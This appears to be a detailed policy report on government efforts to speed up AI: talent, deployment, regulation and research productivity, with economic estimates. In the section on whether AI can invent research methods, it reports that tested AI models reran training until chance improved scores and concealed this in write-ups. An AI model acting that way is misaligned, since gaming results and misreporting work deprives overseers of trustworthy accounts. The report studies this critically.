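The most common explanation for falling computer-science enrolment is that students expect AI to take the jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that companies have cut back on hiring junior programmers and that AI agents now do much of that work. Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer-science department, told MarketWatch that this perception and large layoffs at technology companies had both reduced enrolment. AI's effect is hard to isolate, because companies that hired too many people during the pandemic might have cut jobs anyway. Jacob Light, an economist at the Hoover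 Institution, examined records of more than 50 million course sections and found the first national decline in enrolment in about 20 years. He considers it a warning sign, not proof that AI was responsible, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*.

Some students have moved to related subjects. The National Student Clearinghouse found that nearly 80,000 students were taking data science or data analytics by autumn 2025. *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*, in Government Technology, reports that computer science enrolment fell in 2025 at every University of California campus except San Diego, the only one with an AI degree. But nobody has published how many students switched, so switching could account for a small part of the fall in computer science enrolment or most of it.

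The graduate decline probably has other causes too. New limits on graduate student loans took effect in 2026, but the data don't show whether they affected enrolment (Palmer and Knott, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, 2026). The limits can't be the whole explanation, because graduate computing enrolment had already fallen by 14 per cent in autumn 2025. The number of foreign graduate students, on whom computing departments rely heavily, fell by 5.9 per cent across all subjects that autumn, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges* (2026).

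For AI research, the graduate figures are more worrying than the undergraduate ones. American universities award only a few thousand computing doctorates a year, so they could fill those places from a much smaller pool of undergraduates, provided the strongest students still apply. Smaller classes also have some advantages. Williams College in Massachusetts now has to turn away fewer students from its introductory courses, MarketWatch reported, and other departments have more teachers than they need. Those teachers could run AI courses for biologists and engineers, whom the Genesis Mission also aims to train. The University of Texas at Austin has developed an introductory AI course for students of other subjects.

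### Can public employers keep them?

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about a fifth in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023. Pay is one reason. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctorate at the University of Washington. Very few people get offers like that, but even ordinary industry salaries are well above academic ones. An early-career award from the Energy Department gives a university scientist $175,000 a year for an entire project. Companies can also offer far more computing power, and higher university pay wouldn't make up for that.

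The Energy Department wants its trainees to fill private as well as government jobs, and the Genesis fellowship sends every student to a company. If the aim is to advance frontier AI, researchers may well contribute most at a company. But the public then pays to train people for the employers best able to pay for the training themselves, and universities and government laboratories lose people who would have taught or worked on problems with no paying customer.

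Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left American universities for industry, fewer of those universities' students went on to start AI companies, and those who did raised less money. Joint appointments let professors work in industry without leaving their universities. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google for ten years, and Canada's publicly funded AI chairs can also work part-time in industry. The university keeps the professor's name and some of their teaching, but the professor has less time to supervise doctoral students.

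## Getting AI into use faster

Chips, electricity and researchers add to the supply of AI. Governments also try to raise demand, so that more offices, hospitals and factories use the models that already exist. They can start without waiting years for construction, and some of the measures cost almost nothing.

### How a government speeds up deployment

The most direct way for a government to get AI into use faster is to buy it for its own offices. This gives the supplier income and a well-known customer, which helps it sell to others. Setting a target for AI use costs less, and mainly affects officials, who learn what their superiors will judge them on.

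Subsidies make it cheaper for companies to try AI. In July 2025 Shanghai offered companies 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing and 300 million for using AI models. But companies that would have paid anyway also collect the vouchers.

Some governments set up trial zones with relaxed rules, often called regulatory sandboxes. The EU's AI Act lets a company in a sandbox test its system under a regulator's supervision. The company is not fined under the Act if it follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, but it must still pay for any harm it causes to others.

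A government can also postpone its own rules or override those of lower levels of government. This affects far more companies than a sandbox does, but no regulator watches each trial.

### China's 70 and 90 per cent

The best-known targets are in the "AI Plus" plan from China's cabinet, the State Council (2025). Under the plan, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. But the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration.

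How hard the target is to meet depends heavily on how penetration is measured. The State Council's list of smart devices includes AI-powered phones, connected cars and wearables. If penetration means the share of people who own at least one, China could get most of the way to 70 per cent as people replace their old phones. If it means the share of companies that use agents in their daily work, reaching 70 per cent by 2027 would be extraordinary. An official count of generative AI users falls between these two measures. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 602 million at the end of 2025, about 43 per cent of the population and more than double the number a year earlier.

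The plan also tells ministries and local governments to use public purchasing, build "pilot bases" where companies in an industry can share tools, and tolerate more failed trials. Tolerating failure could matter a lot, because officials have little reason to try something new if a failure ends their career. But with such a broad push, local officials may buy AI to meet the target, whether or not anyone needs it. Local governments encouraged data centres in a similar way, and many ended up mostly idle.

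### American purchasing and America.gov

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, made deals with OpenAI and Anthropic to supply their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged 47 cents. Any agency can afford the chatbots at these prices, though the companies presumably hope that agencies will find it hard to stop using them when prices rise.

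Federal use of AI was already growing fast before the $1 deals, so further growth since then does little to show that the deals caused it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

The most visible federal project is America.gov, a chatbot that the White House launched on 29 September 2026. It uses official websites to answer questions such as how to replace a Social Security card or compare Medicare plans, and it includes links. A White House design team built it using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and the GSA runs it, according to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reported that President Trump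 also signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it.

For now, America.gov only gives information. It declines some tax and legal questions, and users may still need to check its answers against the sources. Even a small error rate would matter, because Google hopes to help 100 million people get federal services faster, according to *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026). If each of them asked one question and one answer in a thousand was wrong, 100,000 people would get a wrong answer.

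The White House plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals on the site by early 2027. That could save a lot of time, but mistakes would become more serious. People can check an answer about a deadline on another page, but a mistake in a submitted application may delay a payment.

### Europe pays a little and postpones a lot

The European Commission launched its Apply AI strategy in October 2025 to get more companies and public bodies to use AI. The Brussels Times reported that by April 2026 the strategy had led to dozens of funding calls worth up to €1 billion, and to plans such as a network of medical screening centres that use AI. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so this comes to roughly €30 per business. The money can pay for demonstrations in a few industries, but most companies will never receive any of it.

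The "AI Omnibus", which the Commission proposed in November 2025, could affect many more companies. It amends the AI Act, which places its strictest duties on makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, keep records and make sure people can oversee them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the date moves from August 2027 to August 2028.

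The Commission's main argument for waiting is that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to show they comply. Without those standards, a small company would have to guess what the law requires or pay lawyers to guess. But the delay makes people who apply for jobs and loans wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. The Act also mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly, so the delay lets more systems avoid the duties even after they begin.

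The AI Act was probably not the main thing holding companies back. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20 per cent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. The share was 42 per cent in Denmark and about 5 per cent in Romania, although the same Act applies in both countries. Differences in skills, company size and industry must explain most of that gap.

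### Overriding American state laws

The United States has no general federal AI law, so much regulation comes from the states. Technology companies complain that they could face 50 sets of rules. Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission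 has the power to override state laws in this way. By late November no statute had settled the matter, and no court had ruled on a challenge by the task force or on the commission's theory, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

A 2024 Colorado act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the court considered whether to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC said the new law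 removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The lawsuit probably made this easier, but Polis had criticised the original act on the day he signed it, and the state had already postponed it once. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that other states were still increasingly passing AI rules.

The leading bill in Congress is much narrower than Trump's order. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached a full House vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats take control of the House in January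 2027, and Trahan now wants the bill to leave stricter state laws in place.

That change would answer the main safety objection but give companies much less of the uniformity they want. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) discusses this trade-off in another proposal, the Great American AI Act. He considers the act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

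The FRONTIER Act would also do little to speed up deployment directly. A hospital deciding whether to use AI cares more about state rules on patients and medical decisions, which the Act would leave in place. US Census Bureau surveys suggest a simpler obstacle, since businesses that don't use AI have most often said it doesn't apply to what they do.

### How many people and companies use AI

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In computing and publishing, the share is above 60 per cent. Gallup surveyed employees instead for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and found a much higher rate of occasional use.

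| Who was counted | What counted as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses, 2026 | Any use by the business | About 25% | Census Bureau |
| US employees, third quarter of 2026 | At work, at least a few times a year | 53% | Gallup |
| US employees, third quarter of 2026 | At work, daily | 16% | Gallup |
| EU companies with ten or more employees, 2025 | At least one AI technology | 20% | Eurostat |
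| People in China, end of 2025 | Generative AI for any purpose | About 43% | China Internet Network Information Center |

These figures can't show which country is ahead. The American survey gives a business with two employees the same weight as one with 200,000, and the European survey leaves out the smallest companies. Some employees also use AI without telling their employer. A government could cite the 53 per cent as a success, but the 16 per cent is probably a better guide to how far AI has changed people's jobs.

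### Does more use mean more output?

Programming is the best place to look for the effects of using AI, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

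This result is impressive, but the developers knew their employer wanted bigger numbers, and they could have submitted more changes by making each one smaller. A change can also stay in the code without being useful.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

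This could happen because coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes 36 per cent of that work, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and fixing problems. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the team can release about 30 per cent more. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56 per cent more. The real shares vary from team to team, but the same kind of limit applies to any job in which AI speeds up only some of the steps. Reviewers may also become slower, because they have more code to read.

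Company accounts show a similar gap. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown. Some of the rest may have adopted AI too recently to see a benefit, and competition can pass savings on to customers without raising profits. Still, buying the tools is clearly the easy part, because companies also have to change who checks work, how quickly managers decide and what they do with the time saved. Computing vouchers do not pay for these changes, and a company can count towards an adoption target before it has begun to make them.

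### People who cannot opt out

Critics of rapid adoption worry most about public services. Someone who dislikes a company's chatbot can often switch to another company, but people who depend on a government benefit have no other supplier, and many cannot afford a lawyer.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly this can go. From 2015 the government used a computer to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The computer spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have hidden income while on benefits. The government then left that person to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

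In 2016 the government increased these checks from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal, and that government lawyers had warned about the method before it began.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. A modern AI system might have detected that people's income was uneven, but better software would not have made officials follow their lawyers' advice. Automation let them repeat the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times before the courts stopped them.

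Supporters of faster adoption reply that slow services also hurt people who cannot go elsewhere. The GAO found that about 110,000 Americans died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability benefits appeal. Some of them died without money the government owed them, though the wait did not necessarily cause their deaths. If AI could sort medical records and find missing documents in minutes, refusing to use it would also harm applicants.

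Governments can avoid much of this conflict by treating approvals and refusals differently. If AI approves a disability claim by mistake, the government loses some money and can investigate later, but a mistaken refusal may leave a sick person unable to pay for rent or food while they appeal. An agency could use AI to speed up clear approvals, and its staff could use the time saved to decide every refusal and every debt themselves. Before Robodebt, Australian officials checked suspicious cases by hand, often by asking employers for the actual pay records.

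## How far more compute and more researchers speed up discovery

When governments pay for more chips, researchers and AI tools, discoveries rarely increase in proportion. Economists have studied this relationship for decades, mostly with data from before modern AI. Their work can be used to check the promises that governments now make about AI and science.

### The equation for ideas

Economists often describe research with an "idea production function". One common version is:

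g = α × R^λ ÷ A^β

- g is the growth rate of knowledge. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually use the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital.
- R is research effort. It combines researchers (S) with capital such as laboratories and compute (K).
- A is the stock of existing knowledge.
- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) shows how much extra progress comes from extra effort.
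- β (beta) shows how quickly new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows.

If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the speed of progress. λ is probably lower, because teams often pursue the same result and laboratories tend to hire the best people first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4, at which doubling the effort speeds up progress by 68 per cent.

Existing knowledge can help researchers, for example by giving them better instruments, but it can also mean that earlier researchers have made the easy discoveries. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares this second effect to an orchard where pickers take the lowest apples first. When β is above zero, the second effect outweighs the first.

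The value of β matters a great deal to governments because it determines whether a single increase in research effort makes knowledge grow faster permanently. It would if β were zero, a case that *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) includes in its scenarios for AI. If β is positive, the boost wears off as ideas get harder to find, and growth stays steady only if research effort keeps rising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a β of 2.4. With that value, a country that doubled its research effort once would eventually be about 24 per cent more productive than it would otherwise have been, a large but one-time gain.

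Some experiments also have to run in sequence because each depends on the previous result. For these cases, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replaces R^λ with a logarithm, which grows much more slowly. Before ideas got harder to find, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress about 178-fold under R^λ, but only about sixfold under the logarithm.

### When one input runs short

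Research effort also depends on how well researchers and compute can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the inputs are complements, so the scarce one holds back the whole project. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this idea to AI companies. If both inputs have equal weight, the formula is:

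R = (½K^ρ + ½S^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

If a laboratory gets ten times as many researchers, or equally good AI agents, but no more compute, its research effort rises 4.3-fold with a σ of 2. With a σ of 1, where the formula becomes the square root of the product of K and S, it rises 3.2-fold. With a σ of 0.5 it rises 1.8-fold, and even an unlimited number of researchers could not more than double it.

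The paper fits its model to data from four AI companies. Compute and researchers look like substitutes in one version of the model, but like complements in another that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the best models. Forecasts of explosive AI progress depend heavily on which version is right.

The last of those three cases gives the same numbers as a simple calculation about time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 for reading, coding and analysis and 50 for laboratory work. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the laboratory work would still take 50 days, so speeding up the first half alone can at most double the project's speed.

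Scientists can partly avoid this limit by starting a second project while the first is in the furnace. Each researcher's output could then more than double, as long as the laboratory had enough furnaces.

### How fast research productivity has fallen

The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided the growth rate of a useful result, such as crop yields, by the effective number of researchers working on it. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers.

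Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold. Bloom and colleagues put the average decline at 5.3 per cent a year, a rate at which research productivity halves every 13 years. The country has to double its research effort that often just to keep growing at the same rate.

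Computer chips show the same pattern. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Counting only the research most relevant to chip density reduces the increase to eightfold. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

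Research productivity sometimes rises, however. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s. The number of new drugs per unit of research effort fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then more than doubled by 2014. That rise started from an unusually low point, and still left the number at about a fifth of its 1970 level.

Another reasonable objection, raised in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, is that constant percentage growth may be the wrong benchmark for ideas. The number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher was adding far more transistors at the end of that period than at the start. Percentage growth is a sensible measure for studying economic growth, but it doesn't show that today's scientists discover less than their predecessors did.

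### Doubling productivity in ten years

The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. If productivity would otherwise stay level, this takes growth of about 7.2 per cent a year.

If research productivity kept falling by 5.3 per cent a year, it would be at 59 per cent of its starting level after ten years. For it to double instead, AI and the rest of the programme would have to make research 3.4 times as productive as it would be without them, which is an extra 13 per cent a year. The table repeats this calculation for some of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

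| Result measured | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Boost needed to double it in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 times |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 3.9 times |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 5.4 times |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 4.1 times |
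| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 2.8 times |
| Cotton yields (including crop protection research) | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | 1.8 times |

Faster progress would make the task harder because it would use up the easy ideas sooner. With the value of β that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy, the boost needed rises from 3.4 times to about 4.2 times.

Based on the bottleneck calculation, AI would have to speed up nearly four-fifths of a scientist's work tenfold to make research 3.4 times as fast. Fields in which half the work is slow experiments could not reach that speed, however much AI sped up the other half.

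The government could also reach its target on paper by counting only discoveries per researcher. That measure leaves out spending on AI, so it could show a large rise in productivity while each discovery cost as much as before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Bloom and colleagues' measure would include this, because it counts all research spending, on chips as well as salaries.

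### What AI companies have measured

AI research should be one of the first fields to speed up, though AI companies' own figures conflict. These companies have the best models and plenty of chips, and they don't have to wait for cell cultures or clinical trials.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, their best result, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

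If those two-to-four-hour tasks were all that researchers did, and the agents' 46 per cent took no human time, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because researchers chose which tasks to give to agents, and someone has to find the ones that went wrong. It could also be larger, because agents help with tasks they can't finish alone. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had much more compute, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. High-level planning was still a small part of what the agents did.

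Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model ability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

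Both statements could be true. AI may help Google release models more often without making each one a bigger advance, or the speed-up may have begun too recently to affect the index. For now, the index is better evidence than the interview, because executives have good reasons to sound optimistic.

Outside researchers are finding the effect harder to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to time programmers with and without AI, but a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the measured speed-up is too low. METR thinks programmers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI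 research were becoming harder to measure.

### Can AI invent a new method?

Epoch AI tested whether AI models can have good research ideas, which is a different ability from finishing a four-hour task. It asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of the largest Gateway grant on Britain's public supercomputers. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

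GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for slower training and excluding improvements that broke the test's rules. Claude Fable 5's method had no benefit. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A laboratory that relied on such reports would have to check every one, which would take up some of the time that AI saves.

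Newer models that apparently knew the human method from their training data also failed to match it fully, so models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies.

The comparison in Epoch AI's test was hard on the models, though, because the human method was a success that its inventors chose to publish. Nobody knows how many failed ideas came before it or were tried elsewhere. Many human researchers would also fail to invent something as good with 3,000 GPU-hours. Giving a dozen researchers the same task and budget would show how far behind the models are.

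### The wave of proofs

Mathematics looks different. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, although a mathematician who had been working on the problem disputes the credit. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with the help of AI, followed in November. OpenAI has also announced results in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

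djbinder, who writes on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to December 2026. The previous record was four in a year, so this was at least 16 times as fast. Not long before, the mathematician Terence Tao had described AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems", in a remark that *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes. That description no longer fits.

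Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof step by step, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. Thousands of agents can also try different approaches at once. In less than four days, the Navier–Stokes agents did as much work as one agent would do in a century of running non-stop. In AI research, by contrast, an invention has to be tested with training runs, and a lucky run can look like a real improvement.

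### More papers on fewer topics

Studies of individual scientists also find large effects, but mostly on the number of papers. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Much of this gap may arise because scientists with more money, students and data, who would publish more anyway, are likely to adopt AI sooner.

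In *Science* in December 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported that scientists' output rose by about a third on one large preprint site, and by more than half on two others, after they seemed to begin writing with language models. This is better evidence that AI itself raised output, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and reviewers have no more time than before to read them. A widely quoted study that credited AI with a 44 per cent rise in new materials at a company laboratory turned out to be unreliable, and MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

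Hao and colleagues also found that AI use was associated with a fall of almost 5 per cent in the range of topics scientists studied. A likely reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so it draws scientists towards established questions. If so, AI could help each scientist while making it less likely that anyone opens up a new field.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explores a related risk using a theoretical model in which new knowledge comes from combining old ideas. As AI takes over more of the research, scientists at first combine ideas from more distant areas. Beyond about 80 per cent automation, they begin to work closer to what they know, and further automation can eventually slow the growth of knowledge. The 80 per cent figure depends on assumed numbers, so it is not a forecast.

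### Which sciences are short of thinking?

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, nearly all of the work is thinking, so extra compute for AI agents can bring results within days. Chip design and electricity-grid planning also benefit quickly, because engineers can test many ideas in simulation before they build anything.

Other fields need more data before extra compute can help much. Researchers who study rare diseases or soil microbes often have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank, and faster chips don't help them build one. In particle physics and astronomy, the data come from a few huge instruments. AI can find more in each measurement, but a new telescope can still take decades to plan and build.

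Chemists and materials scientists mostly have to wait for experiments. Robots can run them day and night, so money for automated laboratories may speed up these fields more than money for supercomputers. Reactor designers also have to wait for the regulator's review.

Medicine has several of these problems. Suppose a drug takes twelve years, four to find a promising molecule and eight for trials and approval. If AI found the molecule instantly, the drug would still take eight years, only 1.5 times as fast. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. But most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI chose molecules well enough to double the success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even though each one still took eight years to test.

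## The economic and humanitarian case for speed

Governments usually defend AI acceleration programmes by promising faster growth and better medicine. In January 2025 the British government cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, which it valued at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. In April 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued that American technology had advanced too slowly since the 1970s, partly because of regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks AI is already raising American productivity. Two other economists, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, have calculated that research repays its cost many times over.

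Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. AI raises economic growth and improves health.
2. Faster AI development brings these gains sooner.
3. Companies invest too little in research because much of the benefit goes to other people. Economists call such benefits spillovers.
4. Public programmes pay for useful work that companies would leave undone.
5. The gains exceed the costs.

A programme needs all five. If a government subsidises a data centre that a company would have built anyway, the subsidy adds nothing to growth, however useful AI turns out to be.

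### How much growth to expect

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, has one of the lowest estimates of AI's economic effect. He expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.55 per cent over a decade and GDP by 1 to 1.5 per cent. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he still held to those figures in June 2026.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity over ten years by multiplying four numbers. AI can help with about 19.9 per cent of tasks, 23 per cent of those are worth automating within ten years, AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost on each, and labour makes up 57 per cent of the total cost. The result is a gain of 0.7 per cent, which Acemoglu lowers to 0.55 per cent because many real tasks are harder than the ones researchers have tested.

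*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses larger numbers in the same framework and gets about 20 per cent. It takes time savings from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, and assumes that automation stays profitable because running a model costs far less than a professional's wage. But even if AI did all the exposed tasks for free, it would save only about 11 per cent of total costs (19.9 per cent times 57 per cent). The paper therefore seems to treat increases in output per hour, which can exceed 100 per cent, as cost savings.

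*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) runs three scenarios through one model. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it saves on each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The paper comes from a research institute at Anthropic, which sells AI, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists for their forecasts.

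| Estimate | Effect on the US economy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, reporting Acemoglu | GDP 1 to 1.5% higher after ten years | About 5% of tasks are worth automating |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | Adoption follows the path of earlier technologies |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 | Effects only slightly larger than Acemoglu's |
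| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 | Close to what the median American adult expects of AI |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Productivity 20% higher after ten years | Savings in experiments carry over to all exposed tasks |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid progress | GDP 25% higher in 2050 than economists otherwise expect | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
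| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | GDP 32% higher in 2030 | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 |

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that low estimates tend to assume that AI stays much as it is, while the highest assume AI that can do nearly any job and improve itself. Acemoglu's 19.9 per cent comes from a 2023 study of what GPT-4 could do, and models have improved enormously since. He agrees that something close to human-level general AI would bring huge gains, but doubts that it is near.

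Better AI would not guarantee much faster growth, though. The economists in the survey gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, and even then they expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in 2050, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 7 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues found that the economists disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The economists mentioned obstacles such as slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of power and chips. The survey closed in February 2026, before AI solved many famous mathematical problems, but those proofs would probably change the economists' growth forecasts less than their forecasts of AI itself.

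Faster science also adds little to productivity at first. In all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, AI's help with research raises labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030, because physical work slows research and new ideas take time to accumulate. They consider this a lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways AI could speed up its own development. Even so, most of the Genesis Mission's contribution to growth would probably come after 2030.

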